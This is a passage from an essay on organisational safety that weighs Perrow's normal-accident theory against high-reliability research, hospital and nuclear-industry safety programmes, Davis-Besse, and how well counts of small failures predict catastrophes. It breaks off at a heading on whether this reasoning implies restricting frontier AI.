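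Perrow's account of regulatory failure may describe the United States more than regulation in general. *Regulatory thrombosis*, an essay on the blog Understanding Society, attributes the failures he documents to the power of American business over Congress and the president, and names France and Germany as democracies that regulate risky industries much better. A companion essay, *Why do regulatory organizations fail?*, notes that complexity and coupling play only a small part in his account of regulators. It suggests that an agency such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission might do better if its scientists, inspectors and commissioners were more tightly coupled. The conclusion of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, from the Tobin Project, argues that capture varies between agencies and that the American system has always prevented it to some degree. If that is right, Perrow's cases are evidence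 of what can go wrong at an agency, but not of how often it does.

### The new argument for abandonment

Perrow's reclassification weakens his original case for abandoning nuclear power, which relied on accidents that no amount of care could prevent. If care would have prevented all five disasters on his list, a supporter of nuclear power can reply that the industry should take more care. The normal accident that Perrow knew best, Three Mile Island, harmed almost nobody. In the 2012 essay he nevertheless repeated that existing nuclear plants should close. He recalled that in 1984 he had expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and that there had been two within thirty, Chernobyl and Fukushima. But he then wrote that neither was a normal accident, so while they may justify his fear of nuclear power, they don't support the theory that led him to it.

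Perrow's writings from 2011 and 2012 contain the parts of another argument, which he does not set out step by step. It starts from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures and people all fail sometimes. Good regulation, attention to warnings and careful planning reduce the danger, but he held that they cannot eliminate the possibility of catastrophe. In practice, these precautions will fall well short of what is possible, because firms often have economic reasons not to try very hard and enough power to weaken their regulators. A catastrophe therefore remains possible wherever a plant holds enough dangerous material. Some industries could cause a catastrophe so large that society should not accept even the possibility of it, so those industries should not exist.

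*Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that the design of the plant made accidents inevitable, whereas the later argument is that the people and organisations in charge cannot be relied on. *The Next Catastrophe* had already said that we should expect executive failures "because nothing is perfect". The later argument does not depend on complexity or coupling, so it applies equally to a simple system that could kill thousands.

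This argument is too broad unless someone says how much harm is too much. *Accidents, Normal* suggested a threshold of hundreds of deaths in a single accident, or the contamination of a large area. Bhopal far exceeded that threshold, yet Perrow had chosen to tolerate chemical plants because they would be hard to replace. The argument therefore still needs his earlier measure, the cost of alternatives.

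After Fukushima, Perrow recommended what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic" thinking, which means asking what could happen as well as what probably will. This is good advice for an engineer deciding where to put a generator, since Fukushima's designers had relied on the absence of any precedent. It is less useful for deciding which industries to close, because a catastrophe is possible in many of them. To choose among them, a government has to estimate roughly how likely each catastrophe is, and that depends on how well people run the plants.

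The hundred plants in the earlier example have a 98 per cent chance of at least one serious accident in forty years. If bad management accounts for nine-tenths of each plant's yearly risk, eliminating all of it would cut that chance to about 33 per cent, but eliminating half would leave it at about 89 per cent. Someone who thinks most disasters are preventable could cite the first figure, while Perrow, who expected reform to be partial at best, could cite the second. Both would still have to consider how bad the accident would be.

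Perrow's own comparison of countries suggests that management affects safety. He wrote in 2011 that European nuclear plants, which he described as generally part of a state-run industry, appear to be safer than the privately owned and poorly regulated plants in the United States and Japan. He gave no accident rates, and he noted that European plants had safety problems too. He also wrote that few nations have the institutions to contain the danger of nuclear power, and that "Japan is not one of them". This implies that some nations do, which is hard to reconcile with his statement later that year that some systems "cannot be made safe, regardless of human effort". If France can run reactors acceptably and Japan cannot, then Japan could close its plants or try to regulate them as France does, and the possibility of catastrophe is not enough to decide between these options.

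Perrow's best reply is that good regulation has to last as long as the plant. The American disaster agency he admired in the mid-1990s was dysfunctional ten years later, and a reactor may run for sixty years. Closing a plant also takes political strength, because an industry that can get its inspections cut will fight closure too. But the plant's opponents have to win only once, while a regulator has to keep its budget and independence every year until the plant shuts down.

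## What does the high-reliability school tell an organisation to do?

A reactor needs careful management for as long as it runs, and Perrow doubted that organisations could sustain that for decades. The Berkeley researchers studied some organisations that seemed to manage their hazards this carefully. Other scholars later turned their findings into five principles for managers, which many safety practitioners now use. The Berkeley researchers themselves gave much less advice, and they described conditions for high reliability that most organisations would struggle to meet.

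### The organisations the researchers chose

The Berkeley group first studied air traffic control, the Navy carriers *Enterprise* and *Carl Vinson*, and the departments that ran the power stations and grid of California's Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E). The sociologist Mathilde Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project*, reports that the group later added the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The researchers picked organisations that already seemed to meet or beat the standard society expected of them, and never intended to test a large sample. Diablo Canyon had little operating history for them to judge, because its first reactor had entered commercial service only in 1985.

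In 1993 Rochlin listed what made these organisations unusual, and Roberts reprints the list. Each must operate safely to be allowed to operate, but must also deliver a high level of service. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output, and people notice and complain almost at once if safety or service declines. Many dangerous businesses do not fit this description. Bourrier says that people now use the term "high-reliability organisation" for any organisation that puts the public at risk, whereas the school's founders never counted even NASA as one.

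The researchers learned mostly by watching people work. Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use, because nobody yet knew enough to ask the right questions. By watching, the group saw ordinary days, which accident investigators rarely do. But Perrow suspected that the researchers had grown too close to their hosts to judge them objectively. The carrier article gives his suspicion some support, since it appeared in a Navy journal, called the Navy a "gracious host" and ended by defending the budget for time at sea. However, it also reported mistakes and strain on board.

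### How a carrier runs its flight deck

Air traffic controllers and grid operators work in stable teams after long training, and controllers keep aircraft miles apart. An aircraft carrier has none of these advantages. Planes take off and land on a short, moving deck while others refuel with their engines running near live weapons. Rochlin and colleagues report that about half of the officers leave each year and that almost the whole crew changes about every forty months.

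The crew learns the work on the ship. Schools on shore teach the basic rules, but no manual explains how all the tasks fit together, and no two carriers are quite alike. Before each deployment the crew goes through a "workup", in which it spends weeks handling single aircraft and then gradually adds more. Almost everyone teaches as well as learns. A typical lieutenant commander trains his juniors while mastering his own job and learning about his next one. Long-serving chief petty officers, who move between similar ships, carry much of the unwritten knowledge.

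Rochlin and colleagues credit the constant turnover with making the ship more reliable, because newcomers question old habits and nobody has time to grow complacent. But they had no carrier with a stable crew to compare it with, and they saw new ideas disappear when the people who had them moved on. Turnover may instead be a handicap that the Navy has become very good at coping with. The evidence for training is clearer. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's workup to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult mid-ocean exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

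The crew also checks its work several times. When a landing aircraft catches a cable, machinery below deck slows the aircraft. The four arresting-gear engines are in separate compartments, and a different team sets each one by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can tear out the tailhook, and one set for too light an aircraft can let it roll off the deck into the sea. People in two other places repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen may be listening on the network for anything unusual.

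In April 1987 the *Enterprise* recorded its 250,000th such landing, which represents about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Experienced crew estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, which the researchers took to mean about one in a million settings. At that rate, a ship would have about a 37 per cent chance (*e*^−1) of completing a million settings without a serious error, so the *Enterprise* may have been no better than the rest of the fleet. The fleet's rate is more impressive, though it rests on people's memories.

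Anyone on the deck can stop flight operations. Even the most junior sailor has a duty to do so when conditions are dangerous, without asking a superior first. Officers may criticise his judgement afterwards, but they do not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right.

Authority also moves from rank to skill as the pace of work rises, so a junior specialist may direct a superior. Psych Safety's summary of La Porte and Consolini adds a third mode for emergencies, in which people follow a script prepared in advance. Changing modes partly answers Perrow's claim that no organisation can be both centralised and decentralised, because a carrier can be each at different times. It is less reassuring about normal accidents, because a script helps only in emergencies that somebody foresaw. At Three Mile Island, the operators made matters worse by doing what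 they had learned to do.

The informality depends on rank. Rochlin and colleagues describe the formal hierarchy as a lubricant for the informal work, because officers know where they stand and gain when the whole unit does well, so they seldom hoard information. The Navy can also enforce rules much more strictly than a civilian employer can. A company that copied the informality without the hierarchy and discipline might get different results.

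Leveson and colleagues dispute that these organisations challenge Perrow's theory. They argue that both systems were safe partly because people had designed them to be loosely coupled. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors with few, carefully managed handovers between them. Carriers had many ways to delay or divert aircraft, particularly in peacetime, when the researchers visited. The argument seems right about air traffic control, where there is usually time to correct a controller's mistake. It is less convincing about carriers, where a pilot may be about to land on a wrongly set cable. If slack explains much of these organisations' safety, managers elsewhere should build in slack before trying to change how their staff think.

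### Five principles for managers

Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew five principles from this research in a 1999 paper. Their central idea is mindfulness, which Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarises as noticing small but important details and being able to act on them. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) describes practices that go with the principles.

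Preoccupation with failure means treating a small lapse or near miss as a sign that something else may be wrong, and distrusting a long run of success. On one carrier, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew grounded all the ship's aircraft, and his superiors commended him. The paper also describes an engineer who received champagne for admitting a costly error, and cites Amy Edmondson's finding that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open. A manager who rewards a low error count may therefore discourage people from reporting errors. But a rising number of reports is hard to interpret, since it could mean either more honesty or more mistakes.

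People who are reluctant to simplify look for a second explanation when the first seems obvious. Organisations can encourage this by rotating jobs, having staff check one another's work and hiring people with unusual backgrounds. A fresh view helped at Three Mile Island. The crew had taken the full pressurizer to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. The leak stopped only after a supervisor arriving for the next shift had them close a backup valve.

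Sensitivity to operations means keeping a shared, current picture of the work. On a carrier, the officers who move aircraft around the deck plan with a scale model of it. When one of the Berkeley researchers tried this, the model deck became so jammed that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe tell business managers to give daily work the same attention. Managers complain that "fighting fires all day" keeps them from planning strategy, but Weick and Sutcliffe call this firefighting probably one of the best investments an organisation can make. They are right that small problems can grow into large ones, but a manager who keeps fixing the same problem should also look for its cause.

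An organisation with a commitment to resilience expects some errors to get past every check and prepares to contain them. The reliable organisations often kept simple methods alongside new technology. Carrier crews read sophisticated radar but logged the data with grease pencils. Dekker and colleagues report that in some of the organisations this mixture let people keep working without electricity and kept them in practice. Weick and his co-authors add that people with relevant knowledge may gather informally around a problem and disperse once they have dealt with it.

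Deference to expertise makes the carrier's shifting authority a general rule. The 1999 paper called it "underspecification of structures", and Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed it. A manager lets the technician who understands a fault decide what to do about it, whatever their rank. This assumes the organisation can tell who understands the fault. In an accident unlike any before it, the person who sounds most certain may just not have noticed what is unusual.

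Weick and his co-authors claimed that mindfulness makes complex systems easier to understand and loosens tight coupling. The first claim is plausible, but the second is weaker, because the steam generators at Three Mile Island would have boiled dry within minutes however alert the crew was. Still, more alert maintenance staff might have found the closed valves before the accident began.

The principles are also hard to test against past accidents, because investigators can nearly always find a warning sign that somebody missed. A fairer test would be to follow organisations that set out to adopt the principles, as many hospitals have.

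### Conditions that the principles leave out

A company can teach the five principles in a training course, but the conditions behind them are much harder to create. La Porte gave a warning in the title of a 1996 article, *High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding and At Risk*. According to Dekker and colleagues, he concluded that other organisations could not simply apply the features his group had found. He thought these features might be necessary for high reliability but not sufficient.

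One condition is thorough technical knowledge of the system. Leveson and colleagues list technical expertise and stable technical processes among the features the original researchers identified, but neither appears among the five principles. Rochlin's *The case for experiential knowledge* (1989) emphasised what people learn by handling equipment, such as a veteran's ability to hear that a boiler is about to break down. He described a colleague who bought an advanced solar heating system for his house and could not find a contractor with relevant experience. Several plumbers burned their hands on collector tubes they had left in the sun, and workers connected two banks of collectors in a way that made the system oscillate.

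Nobody has long experience with a new technology, and experience also builds up slowly where serious trouble is rare. Rochlin noted that nuclear operators had seldom dealt with a real emergency, so they had little basis for trusting their own judgement over the rule book.

Reliable organisations also pay for people and equipment that they do not need on an ordinary day. The Navy runs some units below capacity so that they can take over if another fails, and it trains officers in jobs besides their own. Managers who want efficiency tend to see such reserves as waste. Rochlin found that operators feared modernisation would remove their spare capacity, even though new equipment would let each of them do more. They also expected to lose the chance to learn from small errors how to avoid large ones. Errors might then become rarer but more serious.

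Leaders have to give safety the same priority as output, even when safety delays the work. Roberts describes research by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai in which managers at reliable organisations keep negotiating which goal should come first, and reward staff for both safety and efficiency. Even the Navy finds this hard. Rochlin and colleagues call it a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it is not ready until the danger is serious.

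Good leaders may give way under pressure, and their successors may care less. La Porte therefore thought that reliable organisations needed outside "watchers", such as regulators and citizens' groups, who know enough to spot a decline and have the power to act on it. Bourrier makes outside pressure part of the definition, so that an organisation counts as high-reliability only if society insists that it must not fail.

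Outsiders were monitoring the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant before it generated any power. In 1981 PG&E discovered that it had used the wrong diagrams when strengthening part of the plant against earthquakes. The NRC suspended the plant's new licence and made PG&E check its work.

The commitment must also outlast the people who first made it. La Porte discussed this problem in a chapter on space exploration, in a history NASA (2023) has put online. He drew on studies of nuclear power and nuclear waste, where an organisation may have to keep promises to people not yet born. Each generation of staff needs enough money and training to carry on the work, and outsiders must hold them to their predecessors' promises.

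PG&E's later history shows that one reliable department doesn't guarantee that the rest of a company is reliable. The Berkeley group had watched the company's grid operators in the 1980s, but the operators' care did not spread to the people who maintained the pipelines and towers decades later. In 2010 one of PG&E's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, and killed eight people. In 2018 a worn hook broke on an old PG&E transmission tower and started the Camp Fire, and the company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

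### Did the founders want dangerous technologies built?

The founders did not set out to advise anyone. "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there," Rochlin wrote in 1996 (quoted in Bourrier). They hoped that managers and regulators might take up their ideas, but left that decision to them. They did not keep to this strictly. The carrier article urges the Navy to retain experienced chiefs and give its ships enough time at sea, and La Porte wanted to work out how to design organisations and technology that regulators could easily inspect.

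Most of the advice came later, from management writers including Weick, and it spread well beyond flight decks to banks, museums and car factories. Rochlin had worried early on about the name "high-reliability" because it seemed to imply a fixed standard of performance. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better, since it describes an effort that can fail. Bourrier finds that organisations now want the label partly for their public image. Weick complained that it encourages them to think they have won an honour and can move on to other things, which is a warning sign under his own principle of preoccupation with failure.

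In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a book about nuclear weapons, Sagan presented the Berkeley group as optimists and Perrow as a pessimist. La Porte objected in 1994 that the two approaches were not competing and described his group's research as a continuation of Perrow's, but Perrow disagreed.

La Porte's view is more useful for policy. Perrow asked which dangerous technologies society should keep, while the Berkeley group asked how some organisations managed to run them. The success of a few organisations with a technology doesn't show that the next one will run it well, or that the benefits are worth the risk. Somebody could accept everything the group reported about Diablo Canyon and still agree with Perrow that the country should give up nuclear power.

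### When the conditions are a reason not to build

The Berkeley findings can still help a government decide whether to allow a new technology. The government can ask beforehand whether the future operators are likely to meet the conditions, and what meeting them would cost. A plant may look cheaper than its alternatives only because nobody has budgeted for the spare crews, long training and knowledgeable inspectors needed to run it safely. In Perrow's terms, adding these costs makes it easier for society to do without the technology.

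The conditions also have to last. As an illustration, suppose a plant needs all five of those described above, and each has a 95 per cent chance of surviving any given decade. If they fail independently, the chance that all five survive for forty years is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is about 82 per cent. Losing a condition need not lead to an accident, because a strong regulator may restore a weak management before anything goes wrong. But the conditions can also fail together, as when a company short of money cuts its spare staff and lobbies for fewer inspections in the same year. Anyone relying on high reliability for forty years needs a plan for noticing when a condition has failed, and must be willing to shut the plant until it is restored.

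A harder problem is how organisations become reliable in the first place. The Berkeley group said that the organisations it studied could not risk learning their main tasks by trial and error. Yet the Navy had learned much of its flying that way. When jets and angled decks arrived after the Second World War, crews had no manual and worked out new procedures at sea. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy's written flight procedures as a book of historical errors. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Part of the drop is because the Navy had fewer and better-built aircraft by 2015, but the early losses were still very large. Roberts notes that all the organisations took many years to reach the performance her group observed.

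In 1987 Rochlin and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the Soviet Navy, which was fitting out its first large carrier. They expected the navy to need several workups of two or three years each before it approached the pace of Western carriers, and thought that some people would probably die along the way. The ship, now called the *Admiral Kuznetsov*, went on its first combat deployment in 2016 and, after trouble with its arresting gear, lost two aircraft within about three weeks. The Russian navy had been short of money for much of the time in between, so the case is evidence about the effects of scarce resources as much as of inexperience.

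A navy can survive losing aircraft while it learns, and it mostly puts its own crews at risk, but a country cannot learn to run a technology this way if a single early accident could kill thousands of bystanders. Operators can instead learn from simulators, near misses and other people's accidents, and engineers can build a small version first. These substitutes work best when the small version fails in the same ways as the large one and engineers already know which accidents to simulate. If neither is true, the first operators would have to be highly reliable before they had any way to become so, which is a good reason not to build the full-sized version yet.

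## Does high-reliability practice work when an organisation sets out to adopt it?

The Berkeley group studied organisations that were already reliable, so its work could not show whether an ordinary organisation can become reliable by copying them. Many hospitals have since tried, guided by the five principles. American nuclear power companies had begun a similar effort in 1979, before the Berkeley project existed, by setting up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The most commonly counted failures became much rarer in both industries, though it is hard to say how much these programmes contributed. There is far less evidence that either industry reduced its rarest and worst failures.

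### What the hospitals introduced

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors killed more Americans than road accidents, and hospital leaders began looking to aviation and nuclear power for ideas. Twenty years later the VA Evidence Synthesis Program, which reviews research for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, compared eight guides to adopting high-reliability principles in hospitals. Their most common recommendations were to train leaders, encourage staff to speak up about safety, track errors with better data, train everyone else, and add protections, such as surgical checklists, against specific dangers.

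Much of this practice consists of short routines. At Cincinnati Children's, a hospital in Ohio, key staff meet every day to discuss what might go wrong and how to prevent it. In other hospitals, senior managers walk round the wards asking about hazards, and some nurses and doctors coach colleagues in avoiding errors. Staff report mistakes and near misses, and managers promise to treat honest mistakes fairly. After a serious event, a team looks for the underlying causes and changes the procedures that allowed it.

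These programmes can be expensive. Between 2007 and 2012, Nationwide Children's Hospital, also in Ohio, increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 and their budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million.

When an organisation adopts high-reliability practice, reported incidents can rise at first even if the practice is working. At Yale New Haven Children's Hospital, staff went from reporting one event a month to reporting 29 within three months, according to Children's Hospitals Today (2018). The hospital said its staff had become more alert and its care no more dangerous. That is plausible, but confirming such an explanation, for a hospital or an AI company, takes evidence beyond the number of reports.

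### Fewer serious events in children's hospitals

Many hospitals therefore also count serious safety events, in which a departure from accepted practice directly causes serious harm to a patient. People usually notice serious harm even if nobody files a report, so this count depends less on how willing staff are to admit mistakes.

Cincinnati Children's set out to cut its rate of serious safety events by 80 per cent within four years. *Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Serious Safety Events and Improve Patient Safety Culture* (Muething, Goudie and colleagues, 2012) describes the project, which included error-prevention training, new management arrangements for safety and more thorough investigations. The rate fell by 67 per cent. At Nationwide Children's, the rate of these events fell by 83 per cent in two years.

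Harm fell less in larger groups of hospitals. *Children's hospitals' solutions for patient safety collaborative impact on hospital-acquired harm* (Lyren, Brilli and Zieker, 2017) followed 33 hospitals that had volunteered to join a safety network and paid an annual fee. The members adopted proven ways of preventing infections and other harm, and trained their staff in safety. *Factors Related to Serious Safety Events in a Children's Hospital Patient Safety Collaborative* (Burrus, Hall and colleagues, 2021) analysed 830 serious events at 44 hospitals that shared their data, but did not test any single programme.

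| Hospitals | Period | Serious events per 10,000 patient days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cincinnati Children's | About four years | From 0.9 to 0.3 |
| Nationwide Children's | 2010–2012 | From 1.15 to 0.19 |
| 32 of the 33 network members | 2012–2015 | From 0.77 to 0.52 |
| 44 hospitals sharing data | 2015–2018 | From 0.71 to 0.41 |

None of these results came with a control group, so the rates might have fallen anyway. Hospitals were introducing electronic records and better treatments in the same years. A hospital is also more likely to start a safety programme after an unusually bad period, and its rate would then tend to improve even if the programme did nothing. Burrus and colleagues found that a typical hospital had only about three serious events a year, so chance matters too. A hospital that averages three has about a 20 per cent chance of having no more than one in any given year. Chance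 could therefore make a single hospital's programme look effective, but it cannot plausibly explain the fall across 44 hospitals.

The VA Evidence Synthesis Program found that serious events fell by 55 to 100 per cent in the four most comprehensive programmes it reviewed. It rated the evidence as weak because each programme had been studied only once, without a control group. All four programmes used the same consulting firm. Many of the hospitals were already performing well, so struggling hospitals might not get the same results.

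Researchers later tested the children's network more strictly, using data from 99 member hospitals, which had joined at different times, and adjusting for trends that had begun before each one joined. Membership was associated with improvement in only three of eight kinds of harm: bloodstream infections from catheters, serious falls and harmful drug errors. This evidence is stronger than that from the earlier studies, and it suggests that some of the improvement they reported would have happened without the network.

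It also leaves doubt about which part of the programme helped. A nurse who follows a better procedure for cleaning a catheter may prevent an infection whether or not the hospital's culture has changed. At Cincinnati Children's, a staff survey found more learning from mistakes but less open communication, which would be surprising if openness had made patients safer. *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) compared 25 hospitals in the network and found no association between their overall high-reliability scores and serious harm. Hospitals with better scores for safety culture did have less harm, but the study looked at only one point in time, so a good safety record may have improved the scores rather than resulted from a better culture.

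The improvement may not have lasted. Ehret, Hemway and colleagues (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Reducing Serious Safety Events by Implementing a Proactive Safety Framework*, report that serious events had risen at children's hospitals across the United States over the previous two years. They attribute the rise largely to a surge of sick children in the winter of 2022–23, which led more staff to leave when the pandemic had already increased turnover. Carrier crews stay reliable despite constant turnover, but the Navy trains them together for weeks before each deployment, whereas a hospital has to keep treating patients while its new nurses learn.

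### The Veterans Health Administration

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for American military veterans, tested its high-reliability approach at the Truman hospital in Missouri from 2016 to 2018. The hospital introduced daily visits by leaders, team training, simulations and yearly safety surveys. According to *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022), staff reported more low-harm events, and death and complication rates improved compared with the VHA as a whole. The rate of serious safety events did not change. The death rate began to improve immediately, which is surprisingly fast for a programme meant to change how people work together, so other causes may have contributed.

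The VHA then extended the programme to all 139 of its facilities, starting with 18 in 2019 and adding 54 in October 2020 and the remaining 67 a year later. It gave them training and executive coaching, and introduced four standard practices. *The Role of High Reliability Organization Foundational Practices in Building a Culture of Safety* (2024) lists these as visits by leaders, visual displays of how work is going, safety forums and short team meetings.

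In *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework in a Large Integrated Health Care System* (2024), Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues used this schedule to compare the first 18 facilities with the other 121. Staff at the first 18 became more positive about how fairly the hospital treated mistakes and how openly people discussed them. They also reported more safety events. The less serious kinds of harm rose slightly there and fell at the other sites, perhaps because staff were reporting more of them. Serious safety events did not differ significantly between the two groups.

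That result does not show that the programme failed. The other 121 facilities started the same programme one or two years later, so the comparison could measure only the benefit of starting early. The pandemic disrupted every site, and serious events were so rare that a moderate improvement could have gone undetected. However, the VHA had picked the first 18 because they seemed readiest, which should have helped them.

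*High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies published between 2016 and 2025 and concluded that high-reliability programmes have a positive effect on patient safety. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Only the VHA study compared facilities with and without the programme, both before and after it began. The review also counts the Truman pilot among the studies in which serious events fell, although the original paper reported no change. A US government review by Fricke, Galligan and colleagues (2025) found only two studies worth including.

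Several of the same researchers found no significant link between the programme and injuries to staff who lift and move patients at 124 VHA facilities (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation on patient handling injury rates*). Hospitals can apparently teach people to report more and to feel safer doing so. They can also reduce some common kinds of harm, especially where they know a specific way to prevent it. But nobody has yet shown that adopting the five principles makes the most serious errors rarer.

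### How nuclear companies inspect one another

The nuclear industry started with the more specific problem that the engineer's memo about the stuck valve had never reached Three Mile Island. After the accident there, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and make sure such warnings reached the plants. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), the industry itself gave INPO "quasi-regulatory authority", partly to avoid tighter federal rules.

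About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators and maintenance crews, compare their work with the industry's best practice and help INPO grade the plant. An engineer who runs a similar reactor can recognise a shortcut that an outsider would miss. INPO keeps the results confidential, which encourages people to talk openly but also prevents the public from checking whether a badly run plant has improved.

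INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes, picks out the ones that matter to other companies and tells those companies what to do about them. Its inspectors later check whether the companies have done it. INPO gave some people the full-time job of looking for important warnings, which was an answer to Perrow's point that nobody could have found the important one among thousands of reports.

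In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains how INPO gets powerful companies to listen. He describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's grades. An executive with a poor grade had to face colleagues who believed that another serious accident anywhere could destroy the industry. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when it set premiums.

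This pressure was sometimes not enough without the government, because executives at the annual meeting could embarrass a company but only the NRC could close its reactor. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its management needed major changes, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

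A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980 and none by the early 2000s. This drop improved safety, because each sudden shutdown makes the plant depend on its backup equipment, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with one.

INPO was not the only reason that American plants improved. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, attributes two decades of improvement to the companies, the NRC, INPO and a new focus on the largest risks. Crews had also gained years of experience, and owners had replaced unreliable parts. Owners had a strong financial reason to do so, because a reactor earns nothing while shut down. All American plants belonged to INPO, so researchers cannot compare them with similar plants outside it.

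### The hole at Davis-Besse

INPO's inspections and shared reports did not prevent a dangerous failure at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the relief valve had stuck in 1977. According to the NRC, the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, found severe damage to the lid of the reactor vessel on 5 March 2002. The cooling water in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. Water had leaked through cracks in one of the tubes that pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten a hole about the size of a pineapple through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, kept the cooling water in.

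The leak had gone unchecked for more than four years, according to EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine. The plant had plenty of warning signs in that time. Rust and acid clogged air filters so quickly that workers had to replace them every couple of days. During a refuelling stop in 2000, the NRC's inspector at the plant saw a photograph of the lid covered in rust and acid.

The industry had also considered the danger in advance. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* says that in 1993 the industry concluded, with the NRC's agreement, that serious corrosion of the lid was unlikely because someone would notice the leak first. Experience seemed to support this, as *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department summary, says there had been only two such cases, both in 1987.

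An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the owner for neglecting safety, and found that the owner, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to follow up on what other plants had experienced. INPO existed largely to make sure that plants did this. In a confidential report leaked to the *New York Times*, INPO said that the plant had put production ahead of safety and that other companies might be doing the same.

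INPO's supporters can point out that shared experience did eventually expose the hole. After another plant found dangerous cracks in similar tubes in 2001, the NRC told the owners of comparable reactors to check theirs by the end of that year. FirstEnergy persuaded the NRC to let Davis-Besse run until February. Workers discovered the damage during the inspection that followed, so the system worked, but with little margin.

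Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior NRC managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2004 INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. Outside organisations carried out 20 independent assessments of the plant, and the NRC declared itself satisfied only in 2009.

NRC analysts later estimated that the hole and two other faults had given the plant about a six-in-a-thousand chance of core damage in the year before the discovery. Risk studies have typically put the normal chance for an American reactor at a few in 100,000 a year. At three in 100,000, a hundred reactors would have a combined yearly chance of about three in a thousand. If both estimates are roughly right, Davis-Besse alone was about twice as likely to suffer core damage that year as the whole industry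 would normally be. The average number of unplanned shutdowns could not have revealed this, because the reactor was running smoothly while the acid ate through its lid.

### Do fewer small failures mean fewer catastrophes?

Hospitals and nuclear plants made their clearest gains against failures that happened often and were easy to count. A hospital has many infections to learn from, and it can see within a year or two whether a new procedure works. In 1980 the nuclear industry had hundreds of unplanned shutdowns to investigate. In both fields, outsiders also compared each organisation's results with those of its peers. The children's network sent its members regular reports on how they ranked, while a nuclear executive whose plant did poorly faced disapproving colleagues, a higher insurance bill and a regulator that could close the plant.

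Catastrophes offer much less to learn from. If each of a hundred reactors has a one-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there is an 82 per cent chance that none will melt down in twenty years. If a safety programme makes meltdowns ten times less likely, that chance rises to 98 per cent. Twenty years without a meltdown are therefore very weak evidence that the programme worked, which is why managers count smaller failures instead.

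Many managers have assumed that small and large accidents rise and fall together. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, gave an early version of this idea in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), where he claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. If all of these had the same causes, preventing the small accidents would also prevent the large ones. The assumption is reasonable when a small failure is an early stage of a large one. A catheter infection can kill a patient, so a hospital that prevents these infections also prevents some deaths.

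But small and large accidents often have different causes. In 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overflowed with fuel, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. Gloves and handrails prevent many injuries, but they could not have prevented the overflow. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe.

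Suppose a plant has a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and a fifth of that chance comes from the kinds of small failure that its managers count. If they eliminate 90 per cent of those failures, the risk of catastrophe falls by only 18 per cent. If they do so by moving inspectors away from other dangers, and the risk from those dangers rises by a quarter, a catastrophe becomes slightly more likely than before (1.02 in 1,000), even though the failures in their published record have fallen by 90 per cent.

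Managers can reduce this problem by starting with the catastrophe and working backwards to the failures that could lead to it. At Davis-Besse, that would have meant tracking acid leaks and the clogged filters as closely as unplanned shutdowns. This works only for dangers somebody has thought of, and even then people may misjudge them, as the industry and the NRC did in 1993. Measuring safety also gets harder as an organisation improves, because once a typical reactor has no unplanned shutdowns in a year, a well-run plant and one with a hole in its reactor lid can both record none.

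## Does Perrow's rule call for a ban, a pause or restrictions on frontier AI?

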